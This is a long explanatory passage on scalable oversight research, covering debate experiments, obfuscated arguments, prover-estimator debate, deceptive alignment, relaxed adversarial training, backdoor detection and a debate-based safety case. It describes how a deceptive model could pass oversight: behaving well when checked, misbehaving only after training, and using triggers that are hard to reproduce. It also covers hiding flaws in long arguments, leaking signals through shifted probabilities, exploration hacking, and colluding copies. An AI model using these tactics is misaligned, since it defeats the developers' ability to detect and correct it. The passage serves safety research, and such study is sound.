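*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, a November 2026 research note (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026), tested debate against deliberate deception. It used Auditing Sabotage Bench, a test based on nine existing pieces of AI safety research. The judge sees either a project's original code or a subtly sabotaged version, and has to tell which it is. People do poorly at this. Companies that relied on AI systems to do alignment research would face a similar task, because a sabotaged study can look like an honest one.

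Debate gave little or no improvement over a single AI judge. Running many agents in parallel, each looking for one specific kind of sabotage, did somewhat better, raising AUROC by about 0.09. AUROC is the probability that the judge finds a randomly chosen sabotaged project more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. With this gain, the judge would rank about nine more pairs in every 100 correctly.

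Yudelson and colleagues report that this gain is within noise, so the parallel method may be no better than the single judge either. The project is still under way and draws on only nine pieces of research, so a few unusual cases could change the result considerably.

The null result for debate fits the earlier finding about critics. A critic is useful when it has found something the judge missed, and in a large body of code the hard part may be finding the sabotage. Setting two debaters against each other does not by itself make either of them search more thoroughly. Giving each agent one thing to look for might do so, but a larger test is needed to establish that.

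### As the gap widens

All these experiments use one or a few gaps in ability between the judge and the systems it supervises. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues studied how the chance that oversight succeeds changes with the size of the gap. They used four games between an overseer and a system trying to get past it: debate; Mafia, a party game in which some players hide their roles; a search for hidden backdoors in code; and a wargame.

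They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated g points above another has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)), so a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven. They estimated that when the overseen system was 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor search and 9.4% in the wargame. The rates were lower for stronger systems.

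These estimates already allow for help from intermediate systems. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next, as in iterated amplification. Smaller steps make each stage more likely to succeed but add more stages that can fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that a 400-point step succeeds 40% of the time, a 200-point step 70%, and a 100-point step 80%. Covering the 400 points in two steps then succeeds 0.7² = 49% of the time, and in four steps 0.8⁴ = 41%, so two steps are best. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game.

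Debate did best of the four, but the games involve different tasks, so this is weak evidence that it would be the best way to catch a backdoor. The researchers did not run the full chains of overseers. They calculated the rates from a model fitted to the games, and real chains might do better or worse. Even so, an overseer that fails about half the time at a gap of this size could not be the only protection against an irreversible mistake.

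### Average accuracy and the worst case

The results are fairly consistent across the experiments. Debate helps when the debaters have evidence or skill that the judge lacks and the judge can check the decisive point once someone raises it. It does little when the critic has found nothing useful, and it can do harm when a weak judge is swayed by long or confident arguments. This is a good reason to include trained critics in ordinary AI training, where developers can measure the effect and correct mistakes.

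These results don't give a worst-case guarantee, because an average can stay the same while some cases get much worse. Carro and colleagues gave judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, either a true or a false general belief before the debate. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%, but it rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the false one. A system that knew which judges held a false belief could deceive them far more successfully than the overall figure suggests.

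An experiment's results depend as much on the choice of opponent as on the choice of question. Unlike the theorems about debate, an experiment covers only the opponents its designers used, often ordinary models told to defend a wrong answer. In Kenton and colleagues' work, the judge's preference for long answers became a serious weakness only when training rewarded the critic, Bob, for exploiting it. A test with untrained critics might have missed it.

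Researchers also choose questions with known answers so that they can score the judge. The questions people most need help with have no known answers, and a plausible falsehood may be harder to tell from sound reasoning there than in mathematics. Accuracy on questions with known answers is evidence about accuracy on the others only if the judge makes similar mistakes on both.

A more demanding experiment would train a debater to win with false answers, then report its success against the most vulnerable judges and on the most vulnerable questions. Kenton and colleagues took a small step in this direction by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. Alice soon learned during training to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The researchers call this a relatively mild stress test and leave models that have learned to be deceptive for later work. The test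 also doesn't show what happens when lying is easier than finding the truth, which might be the case if a dishonest debater can make an argument so long that its opponent cannot find the flaw.

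## Can a dishonest system hide a flaw that nobody can find?

A debater can win with a false argument if its opponent knows that the argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They found it in 2020 in debates between people about physics problems, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. They recruited judges online, tested them for careful reasoning and kept only those who got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debated problems would be hard for them.

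By then the team had blocked several dishonest tactics. Cross-examination, for example, stopped debaters from changing the meaning of a claim halfway through. But a dishonest debater could still build a long argument that contained a fatal error, without knowing where the error was. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

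Honest arguments could also become very long. The researchers partly wrote out two for comparison, and less than half of each argument already contained about 30 claims. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on one of the smallest claims, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect. This evidence comes from one small group, though. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the hidden flaws was told that the group hadn't tested this systematically.

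### One false claim among a million

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. This published 617-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no factor between 2 and its square root. Both sides can run a primality test, so both know she is wrong. She splits the range into ten parts, chosen so that the factor seems equally likely to be in any of them, and claims that none contains a factor. Nine of these ten claims are true. Bob has to challenge one, and he has a one in ten chance of picking the false one. Alice then splits the part he picked into ten more.

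After six rounds there are a million possible sub-ranges, and Bob has a one-in-a-million chance of having reached the one that contains the factor. It would take about 300 rounds to reach single numbers that a judge could test by division. If Bob chooses the wrong sub-range even once, every later claim Alice makes is true and the judge finds nothing wrong. To choose correctly every time, Bob would have to be able to factor the number.

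Alice can use the same trick without factoring. She picks a related statement that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. Suppose she has to defend the claim that a bridge will survive a flood, when it will fall. She argues that the rock under the central pier is sound, and that if the rock is sound, the bridge will survive. Exactly one of these claims is false, if we read "if" as logicians do: the first if the rock is cracked, the second if it is sound. Bob can't tell which unless he knows whether the rock is sound. Alice can defend each claim by the same method, and after 20 rounds she has about a million small claims, only one of which is false.

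This undermines the idea behind debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie. One part of Alice's argument is false, but Bob has no practical way to find it. Alice doesn't need to know which part is false either, so lying takes her very little work.

### Why the judge can't reject every suspicious argument

Bob can still tell the judge that one of Alice's claims must be false. But if that were enough to win, a dishonest Bob could defeat any long honest argument by saying the same thing. The two cases look almost identical to the judge because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct. If one step in a million is wrong, a judge who checks 1,000 at random has a 99.9% chance of finding no mistake.

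Bob might instead argue that Alice is using a suspicious kind of argument. This could work for RSA-2048, because he could explain that factoring is known to be hard, so failing to find the factor shows very little. It may be harder in physics. An expert who has solved many problems may feel that an approach is making things messier than necessary, but may not be able to prove this to a layperson.

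The theorem that debate reaches all of PSPACE avoids the difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only claims in a smaller class called MA. These are claims for which one system could write out a proof that a fast procedure, possibly using random numbers, can check. The debaters might then as well write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to imitate people look for mistakes.

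Amplification has the same problem. A reply under the post explains that amplification's equivalent of an obfuscated argument is dividing a question into subquestions, some of which the model can't answer. If the model guesses at those, the resulting tree can look just like one that divides the question well, and an overseer can't always tell them apart without examining the whole tree. Even if every copy of the assistant is honest, the copies may combine their guesses into a wrong answer.

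A long argument can still be safe to trust if random checks would probably find a flaw in an argument of its length, or if it is robust enough to fail only when many steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

### Making Alice find the error

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by having Alice write out every step, so that Bob can search them all. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this is often impractical. A model may reach an answer in fairly few steps, while an argument that people could judge needs far more. If the number of steps were cubed, 10,000 would become a trillion. The debaters could then explore only part of the argument, which would let Alice hide a flaw in the rest.

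Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, therefore give the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits up the claim. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely the parts are to be true, and Alice has to find where his estimates are wrong. In outline:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward if a random yes or no drawn with that probability matches her answer.
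2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The system draws one combination at random using Bob's probabilities, and a rule agreed in advance turns it into a yes or no for the claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The size of the difference sets the amount.
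5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with Bob's probability for it.
6. At the last level, a person judges the claim, and the person's verdict replaces the random draw.

In the factoring example, Bob knows from the quick test that "no factor in this range" is false, so he gives it a probability of zero. When Alice splits the range into ten, he says that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The main claim is false in every case he considers possible, which agrees with his earlier estimate, so Alice gains nothing.

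Taken separately, each subclaim now has a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks one and a person can settle it immediately. If she says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so she averages zero. She also averages zero if she says it is too high. To average more than zero, she would have to know where the factor is. Under the older rules, Bob lost when neither side could find the flaw, but here Alice gains nothing when that happens.

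The rules must also stop Bob from rejecting a true claim. If he gives a true claim too low a probability, he must also give at least one subclaim too low a probability, or his estimates will contradict each other. An honest Alice follows his largest error down the tree until he contradicts himself or a person's verdict contradicts him. Bob can make the error smaller at each level, so the rewards grow at each level to compensate.

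### What the theorem guarantees

The argument's stability determines how far Bob can shrink the error. A split is ρ-stable if the main answer has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, even when the errors coincide in the most damaging way. The later protocol by Li and colleagues uses the same measure of sensitivity, ρ. For a majority verdict that two-thirds of the studies support, ρ is 4. An error of 0.8 in the main claim then requires an error of at least 0.2 in some subclaim, and the protocol makes rewards four times larger at the next level.

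For a debate with d levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits are ρ-stable, she has an honest strategy that scores at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however powerful Bob is.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average score to at most s/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where s is the share of questions she answers correctly. The margin η can be as small as one likes, but Bob's computing needs grow as 1/η².

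With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice scores at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. An Alice who is right on only half of the questions scores at most about 0.0020 plus η. Alice therefore scores higher by answering correctly if η is small enough. The limit on a dishonest Alice's score doesn't require stability, so she can't exceed it by choosing a fragile argument.

The new protocol also needs fewer training debates to detect a difference. If Bob followed one of ten subclaims at random at each of three levels, he would reach a single hidden flaw once in 1,000 debates on average. When ρ is 4, the new protocol needs on the order of 4³ = 64 debates to give a useful signal.

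But Bob may need to do a lot of computation. The bound on the size of his strategy is proportional to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step, so going from five subclaims to ten multiplies the bound by about 65,000. The bound counts calls to Alice's own strategy, and Bob needs only "comparable" computing power in that sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that q stays small as questions get longer.

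The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find this Bob. It constructs him by adjusting his estimates whenever Alice can tell them apart from the truth, which developers can't do because they don't know the truth. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him. The researchers recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent adapted to her current strategy.

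The result for a dishonest Alice holds only on average over questions, so she might still win with a false answer on some of them. The theorem therefore gives no worst-case guarantee. The theory is also still changing. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a version dated July 2026 corrects the error.

### True claims that the protocol rejects

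Suppose Alice claims that a large prime has no factor below its square root, and defends this by splitting the range into ten parts and claiming that each part contains no factor. All ten subclaims are true. Bob can falsely say that exactly one of them is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. He is then completely wrong about the main claim, but the probability he gives each subclaim is off by only 0.1. For this split, ρ is 10, the same as the number of subclaims.

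If the rewards grow only fourfold at each level while Bob can shrink his error tenfold, he gains by lying and the honest Alice loses. Setting the rewards for ρ = 10 would restore the guarantee, but over six levels Alice's guaranteed score would fall to one in ten million. The protocol would then be no better than searching the tree at random.

Alice needs only one stable argument, and for a prime number she could give a different kind of proof. For mathematics in general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check and using debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. Like Li and colleagues, they think people should distrust fragile arguments built on rough human judgements.

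This is a reasonable default, but it excludes conclusions that people need. For example, to show that a program has no hidden backdoor, Alice may have to show that each of thousands of parts is sound. Many claims about worst-case safety have this form, because they are true only if something is absent everywhere. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell honest arguments of this kind from obfuscated ones. Prover-estimator debate rejects both, so it blocks false conclusions but also true ones that an honest system knows.

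Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the honest side's task to writing code that a reviewer can trust. The reviewer may not be able to find a bug, but can estimate where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the programmer provides enough tests, the reviewer can accept the code even while doubting any single test. It is not yet known how often real arguments can be supported this way, and the paper includes no experiments with trained models.

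### When the person at the end makes mistakes

Every version of debate ends with a judgement that the theory treats as correct. If judges share a bias, Alice can choose subclaims that exploit it. Suppose judges tend to believe reassuring statements, and Alice falsely claims that a dam is safe. She supports this with one false subclaim, worded reassuringly. An honest Bob gives both claims a low probability and loses when the judge accepts the subclaim. If he instead predicts the judge's mistake and gives the subclaim a high probability, he contradicts his low estimate for the dam, and Alice gains from the contradiction. Bob can avoid a loss only by agreeing from the start that the dam is safe.

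In their September 2026 paper on human–AI deliberation, Zhang and colleagues include the person's mistakes in the mathematics. A model defends a claim while a person checks details of it, and the person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. Each round has two error bounds. The bound q is the highest chance that a check would pass a false claim even if the person carried it out correctly. The bound e is the highest chance that the person carries it out incorrectly. Treating every botched check as one that passes a false claim, the chance that a false claim survives n checks is at most

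[1 − (1 − e)(1 − q)]ⁿ.

A true claim survives with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ, provided the model always answers adequately. These bounds hold even if the model adapts its answers to everything the person has asked.

Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). A person can check the claim by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and comparing the results. Each check exposes a wrong product at least half of the time, so q is 0.5. If the person makes a mistake on up to 5% of checks, five checks limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most 4%, but the chance of accepting a correct one could fall to 77%. With ten checks, the figures are 0.2% and 60%. Extra checks catch more false claims, but each one is another chance for the person to reject a true claim by mistake.

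Random checks don't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. If each check examines one random step and only one step in a million is wrong, the chance q that a check misses the flaw is 0.999999. Even someone who never made a mistake would need about three million checks to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Zhang and colleagues also ask when several small checks are better than one large one. They compare five random checks with multiplying the matrices directly, for the same total effort, and allow at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product and a 10% chance of rejecting a correct one. The five checks meet both limits, at 3.3% and 8.9%. Direct multiplication slightly exceeds the first, at 6.2%. But nobody has measured how mentally demanding each method is for this task, and the researchers used assumed values. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, it also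 meets both limits.

The bound e also has to hold for whatever answer the model gives. If some wording would fool almost everyone, e is close to 1 and passing the check provides almost no evidence. Security amplification targets the same danger by trying to reduce hard questions to ones too simple to contain an attack. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which explanations from language models made people faster at fact-checking but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. An average error rate from ordinary use would not reveal this. The paper's own simulations used only language models, so they don't estimate e for people.

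### What else the judge learns

Even when the verdict is correct, Alice can use the debate to influence what the judge believes about something else. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove the bridge is unsafe with true evidence that she selected because it also points to neglected maintenance, although the question didn't ask who was to blame.

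Holland and colleagues measure how much a debate reveals about such a hidden question, Q, by its mutual information:

disclosure = (uncertainty about Q given the task) − (uncertainty about Q given the task and what the judge sees).

Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a yes-or-no question with even odds has one bit. If someone could infer the answer from the debate with 90% accuracy, about 0.47 bits would remain, so the disclosure would be 0.53 bits. The measure counts information that the record contains, whether or not the judge notices it. A high value shows that Alice had a channel for influencing the judge, but it doesn't show that the judge's beliefs changed.

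Their main result concerns the probabilities that Alice states in the doubly-efficient protocol. She raises every probability by a small amount Δ to signal a yes about Q, or lowers it by Δ to signal a no. When the computation's sensitivity K is 1, she can shift each probability by up to about 0.0004 and her chance of winning hardly changes. The steps' random outcomes then reveal Q, as many tosses reveal a coin's slight bias.

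Over T steps, the disclosure grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until little uncertainty about Q is left. For a fixed shift, it therefore grows at least linearly with the length of the debate. The theorem assumes that each step's true probability is between 1% and 99%, since a step with an almost certain outcome can carry little signal.

With a shift of 0.0004, Δ²T reaches 1 only after about six million steps, so a short debate would reveal very little this way. The leak matters more in the long debates the protocol was designed for. Alice's largest safe shift is proportional to 1/K, so Δ²T is proportional to T/K². Whenever K grows slowly enough for the protocol to save human effort, T/K² keeps growing as debates get longer.

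To fix this, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a whole run of steps. The judge averages the differences between Alice's stated probabilities and people's actual judgements over the last W steps, and Alice loses if the average is too far from zero. Random errors tend to cancel out in the average, but a constant shift does not. When K is 1, a window of 10,000 steps is long enough to detect a shift of about 0.00007. For true claims, an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who shifts her probabilities by at least the detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time.

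This repair requires the judge to collect human judgements on every step in the window. Alice can also make her shift just too small to detect. To stop the total disclosure from growing, the window has to grow in proportion to the debate, which uses up some of the human effort the protocol was meant to save. Holland and colleagues claim only that the repair limits the strategy they studied. If Alice alternated between raising and lowering her probabilities, and reversed the pattern to signal the opposite answer, the shifts would cancel out in the average but still reveal Q to anyone who knew the pattern.

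## Does the trained system keep what the procedure promises?

Even if the overseer is right about every answer it examines, a model trained on its judgements can fail on inputs that did not come up in training. Many different models would give the same good answers in training but behave differently on other inputs.

Christiano illustrates this by imagining that human evolution was an alien project to breed a mathematician. The aliens give people problems and remove anyone who refuses to solve them, and after a few generations everyone works faithfully. But people may be working only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape. The aliens could grade every answer correctly without discovering this.

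An AI system could likewise have an aim its developers never intended, and behave well whenever it expects to be checked. AI safety researchers call this deceptive alignment. *Giving AIs safe motivations* therefore separates two tasks: getting an AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and stopping it from faking good behaviour in ways that spoil the evidence about how it would behave on other inputs. Amplification and debate mainly help with the first.

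### Two guarantees

Christiano asks for two guarantees: good average performance, and no catastrophic act on any input. A correct training signal directly supports only the first.

The second guarantee requires the system to always behave acceptably, even if its answers aren't always good. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which builds on Christiano's proposals, counts honest mistakes and doing nothing useful as acceptable. The standard has to be strict enough that a system which always meets it and earns a high average reward is good enough, but not so strict that requiring it makes a hard problem much harder.

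Good behavior in training is some evidence of good behavior in deployment if the inputs come from the same source. Hubinger considers a model that has behaved acceptably on m training inputs and will receive n more in deployment. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in deployment is n/(m + n + 1). After a million training inputs, that chance is about 1% for 10,000 further inputs and 50% for a million.

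A deceptive model might also misbehave at random, which succeeds if its first offence comes after training. Suppose developers correct the model if they catch it misbehaving during training. With a million inputs in training and a million in use, the model's best strategy has a 50% chance of getting it through training and then a 50% chance of producing misbehaviour in use, so it succeeds 25% of the time. With only 10,000 inputs in use, the best strategy succeeds about 0.4% of the time.

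These calculations assume that the model can't detect any difference between training and use. That is hard to arrange, since even the date may be enough to tell them apart.

### Searching, proving and looking inside

In 2018 Christiano discussed adversarial training, verification and transparency as ways to pursue the second guarantee. He thought they were much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the model, and he hoped amplification would provide such an overseer.

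In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers train the model on those inputs. Some failures may remain however long the search lasts. Suppose the Nth failure is found after 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would find 24 failures, and a thousand times as much computing power would find only ten more. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, retraining a filter only doubled the time people needed to fool it.

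An adversary cannot produce some inputs. Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. The adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the failure in training, but someone may publish the factors one day. A deceptive model could use any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce as its trigger.

Verification replaces the search with a proof that no input leads to bad behaviour. It is hard to apply to large networks, and it needs a precise definition of bad behaviour, which nobody has for the failures that matter most. Christiano suggested defining bad behaviour as anything a slow but trusted model of the overseer would classify as catastrophic. Developers could then prove that a fast model never behaves that way, and repeat the proof after each round of amplification. A critic objected that such a proof might require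 consulting the slow model far more often than training does. Christiano replied that the extra computation might be small if the property is easy to satisfy and the model's main task is hard.

Transparency means examining how the model reaches its outputs. Christiano argues for it on the grounds that a model's intelligence comes from training. A part that does nothing during training can't have become intelligent, so an intelligently harmful plan must use parts that were active then. In some sense, the model must have been checking whether the conditions for harm held during training. The overseer can look for that check on ordinary training inputs and doesn't need to find the input that triggers the harm.

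Christiano called this argument extremely subtle and easy to get wrong. He warned that repeatedly training away the failures an overseer finds may leave only those the overseer can't understand. If developers have any doubt about their methods and discover a potential catastrophe, he thinks they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### Describing a bad input without producing it

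In relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed, the adversary only has to describe a kind of input on which the model would misbehave, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input. The overseer then uses transparency tools to judge what the model would do if it received an input that fits the description.

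Hubinger estimates the risk from the most worrying description the adversary can find:

chance of unacceptable behaviour ≈ the largest value of (chance that an input in use fits the description) × (chance that the model misbehaves on an input that fits).

Suppose that one input in 10,000 will contain the factors and that the model would misbehave on 99% of those. The product is about one in 10,000, and training penalises the model accordingly, even though nobody has factored the number. Multiplying by the chance that an input fits the description gives little weight to far-fetched descriptions. Otherwise, the adversary could always propose "inputs that make this model want to kill everyone", and no model could pass. Very broad descriptions don't help either. Every input fits "any input at all", but the overseer then has to answer the original question of how likely the model is to misbehave.

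The overseer in this scheme consists partly of copies of the model it inspects. Those copies may already be misbehaving, a danger Hubinger calls the recursion problem. One remedy is to have an older, trusted version do the inspecting. If it finds a fault, it can search the saved versions for the point where the fault appeared, and developers retrain from just before that. If each inspection halves the range left to search, 1,000 saved versions take about ten inspections. But the remedy works only if a model can't learn to deceive the overseer between one inspection and the next.

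Even an honest overseer has to estimate both probabilities well, including for inputs it can't produce. A description that exposes the fault must exist, the adversary must be able to find it, and training must be able to reach a model that passes. A model would be especially hard to judge if it were harmless now but would become deceptive with more time to think, or if it could predict what the overseer will accept and misbehaved only when it expected the overseer to miss it.

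### Can an amplified overseer check each new model?

The inductive argument for amplification works only if every assistant in the chain is safe, but ordinary training makes each one good only on average. In an online discussion of Christiano's research agenda, a reader asked how he would close this gap.

Christiano answered that about half of the amplified overseer's tasks should be to check that the current assistant is safe. An overseer that does well on average must then be good at checking. Good average performance is enough here because the overseer can repeat a check. A 10% failure rate means that 10% of the checks fail, not that the assistant acts catastrophically on 10% of inputs. If the failures are independent, five checks in a row will all miss a fault only once in 100,000 times.

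A reader pointed out that if training takes more than 100 steps and 99% of the assistants are safe, some may still be unsafe. Christiano replied that developers could freeze an assistant that seems safe and test it for much longer.

The reader then questioned the learning theory behind the proposal. A regret bound limits the total loss over a sequence of tasks but doesn't determine when the losses occur. If an overseer has made 1,000 fewer mistakes than the bound allows, it could get the next 1,000 checks wrong without breaking the bound. Christiano agreed and said developers would need to run 1,001 checks, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training.

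Christiano also agreed that the bound covers only the inputs the model trains on. After release, an assistant could perform arbitrarily badly until developers collected corrective data, which is generally impossible after a catastrophe. The reader added that people might be far too slow to supply the data. Christiano hoped to avoid this by breaking questions down until people answered only very simple ones, which a model could learn to answer reliably in any situation. He thought that if amplification works at all, there is a more than 50% chance of reducing people's role to small questions or removing it.

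His answer requires checking to be "not too hard", meaning that it divides into subtasks the assistant can learn. He treated this as something researchers still had to achieve. Repeated checks also add little if the same disguise fools the overseer every time.

### Limits on detecting rare misbehaviour

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a simpler version of the problem as a game. An attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, then receives a randomly chosen input, the trigger. The attacker builds an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a share ε of inputs. The trigger is random because hiding the change would be too easy if the attacker could choose it. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the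 trigger, and has to work out which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how varied the attacker's possible functions are. It is the largest number of inputs on which those functions can produce every possible pattern of answers.

The defender learns a new function from a sample of the suspect function's answers and uses it to predict the answer on the input being checked. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 answers has at least an 80% chance of containing none that were altered. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's answer.

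Christiano and colleagues prove, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker who can use any polynomial-size circuit can hide the change from every polynomial-time defender. The attacker scrambles the program so that its special treatment of the trigger looks like the rest of the code, and the defender can recognise the trigger hardly better than by chance.

Some simpler programs can be defended quickly. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches an answer. If a tree has 1,000 end points and the inputs are random strings of bits, fewer than one input in a million will take 30 or more questions. If an attacker changes the answers on very few inputs, those inputs must lead to a rarely reached end point in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender can therefore reject any input that takes an unusually long path. This defence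 examines how the program reached its answer and doesn't require learning a replacement program.

Christiano and colleagues studied this game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, but they point out that the analogy is flawed because a deceptive model's trigger isn't random. It arises from the model's design and training data. Learning a replacement may not help, since similar learning produced the deceptive model. But ordinary training is unlikely to scramble a model as thoroughly as their attack does, and developers have the whole training history. In the cryptographic example, a defender who had the original secret key could easily detect the trigger.

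These results give a reason to study how a model works and how it came to work that way, though they don't show that deceptive models are impossible to detect. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small.

### Repairing errors while the system runs

Low-stakes alignment relies on continued training to correct failures after release, so developers don't have to find every failure in advance. *Low stakes alignment* explains that this works only if no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources. If one tries, further training must change its behaviour before it does irreversible harm.

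The safety case that Hilton and colleagues sketched at AISI in 2025 uses debate to get the training signal right and continued training to keep the model's behaviour in line with it. They imagine a slightly superhuman agent doing AI research inside a company. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. During the run, every action is judged by debate, and the agent regularly trains on the results. A version of the model trained as a checker also debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

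Christiano's bound on the total loss, ρk√T, assumes a perfect training signal. Hilton and colleagues allow for a share ε of errors, which changes the bound to the order of

ρk√T + ρεT.

Suppose ρ and k are both 1 and ε is one in 1,000. Each term is 1,000 units over a million decisions, but over 100 million decisions the first term is 10,000 and the second is 100,000. The upper limit on the average loss per decision therefore levels off near ρε instead of shrinking to zero.

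The safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small during use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Each claim rests on further assumptions. The table includes the theorem for prover-estimator debate, which appeared after the sketch.

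| Claim | Assumption | Evidence | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models of realistic size can play almost perfectly | The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but he may need a lot of computation | Partly proved |
| 1 | Training has settled | Rewards stop rising and outputs look reasonable | Developers can check this in each run |
| 1 | Ordinary training can find almost perfect play in a realistic time | Fast methods exist for much simpler games | No |
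| 1 | If training settles on worse play, the likely cause is a model holding back | "Mostly a hunch" | No |
| 1 | The models are not holding back | No reliable method exists | No |
| 2 | A debate gives nearly the same answer as examining every branch of the argument | The theorem, for stable arguments | Proved under conditions |
| 2 | Small errors in the probabilities don't change the answer | None given | No |
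| 2 | Examining every branch would lead to the truth | Theoretical arguments, though a debater might change a term's meaning between branches | No |
| 2 | Human judges don't share serious biases | Earlier debate experiments, mostly on one reading task and with few levels of argument | Partly |
| 2 | The model that imitates the judges is accurate and does not collude | Proposed tests of whether it is able to scheme | No |
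| 3 | Retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy | An argument from how the process should work | No |
| 4 | Sabotage needs many bad actions | Proposed threat modelling | No |
| 4 | The agent can't take that many in one run | A calculation from the error rate, if separate runs can't coordinate | No |

The last row shows how an average error rate could limit deliberate sabotage. Suppose sabotage requires ten bad actions in a run of 1,000, and each action independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being bad. The chance of ten or more bad actions is then about one in nine million. But a scheming agent's errors need not be independent. It could behave perfectly in 999 runs and badly throughout the next, and its average error rate would still be one in 1,000. Retraining prevents the sabotage only if it takes effect before the agent takes its tenth bad action.

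Hilton and colleagues cautiously assume that each error is as harmful as the agent can make it, and rely on the restricted setting to limit the damage. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch. Where a few errors are enough to cause disaster, claim 4 fails by definition and claim 3 fails because retraining comes too late. They suggest training on actions the system is considering before it carries any out, but are far from confident that this would work. They also see a more modest use for the scheme, which is to have carefully restricted early systems help with alignment research before developers build more dangerous ones.

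### Equilibria that training may not reach

Hilton and colleagues argue that high performance in training implies approximate alignment, and they call this argument an asymptotic guarantee. It describes the result of successful training, so developers also need evidence that their training came close to that result.

Debate's guarantees apply at a global equilibrium, where neither side could raise its average score by any change in strategy. Training improves a model through many small changes, so it may stop at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps but a large one would. Rewards level off in both cases, so a plateau doesn't show which kind of equilibrium training has reached.

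Suppose Alice relies on a false argument that Bob could defeat with an objection he makes once in a billion debates. Over ten million training debates, the objection has only a 1% chance of coming up. If it doesn't, training can't reward it, so Alice keeps winning.

Bob may also avoid raising the objection so that training doesn't reinforce it, which is called exploration hacking. Alice and Bob may be copies of one model, so they could share a reason to keep the objection from people.

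One proposed test freezes Alice and trains Bob further to beat her. If her score hardly falls, she probably wasn't relying on strategies that Bob had avoided. Another test takes the best of many attempts at each task by a weaker, trusted model to estimate how much improvement exploration should have found. Hilton and colleagues describe these as early ideas. With this approach, nobody has to define scheming, because developers only need evidence that the model isn't giving up large rewards. But if the reward is wrong, better exploration may just find better ways to exploit it.

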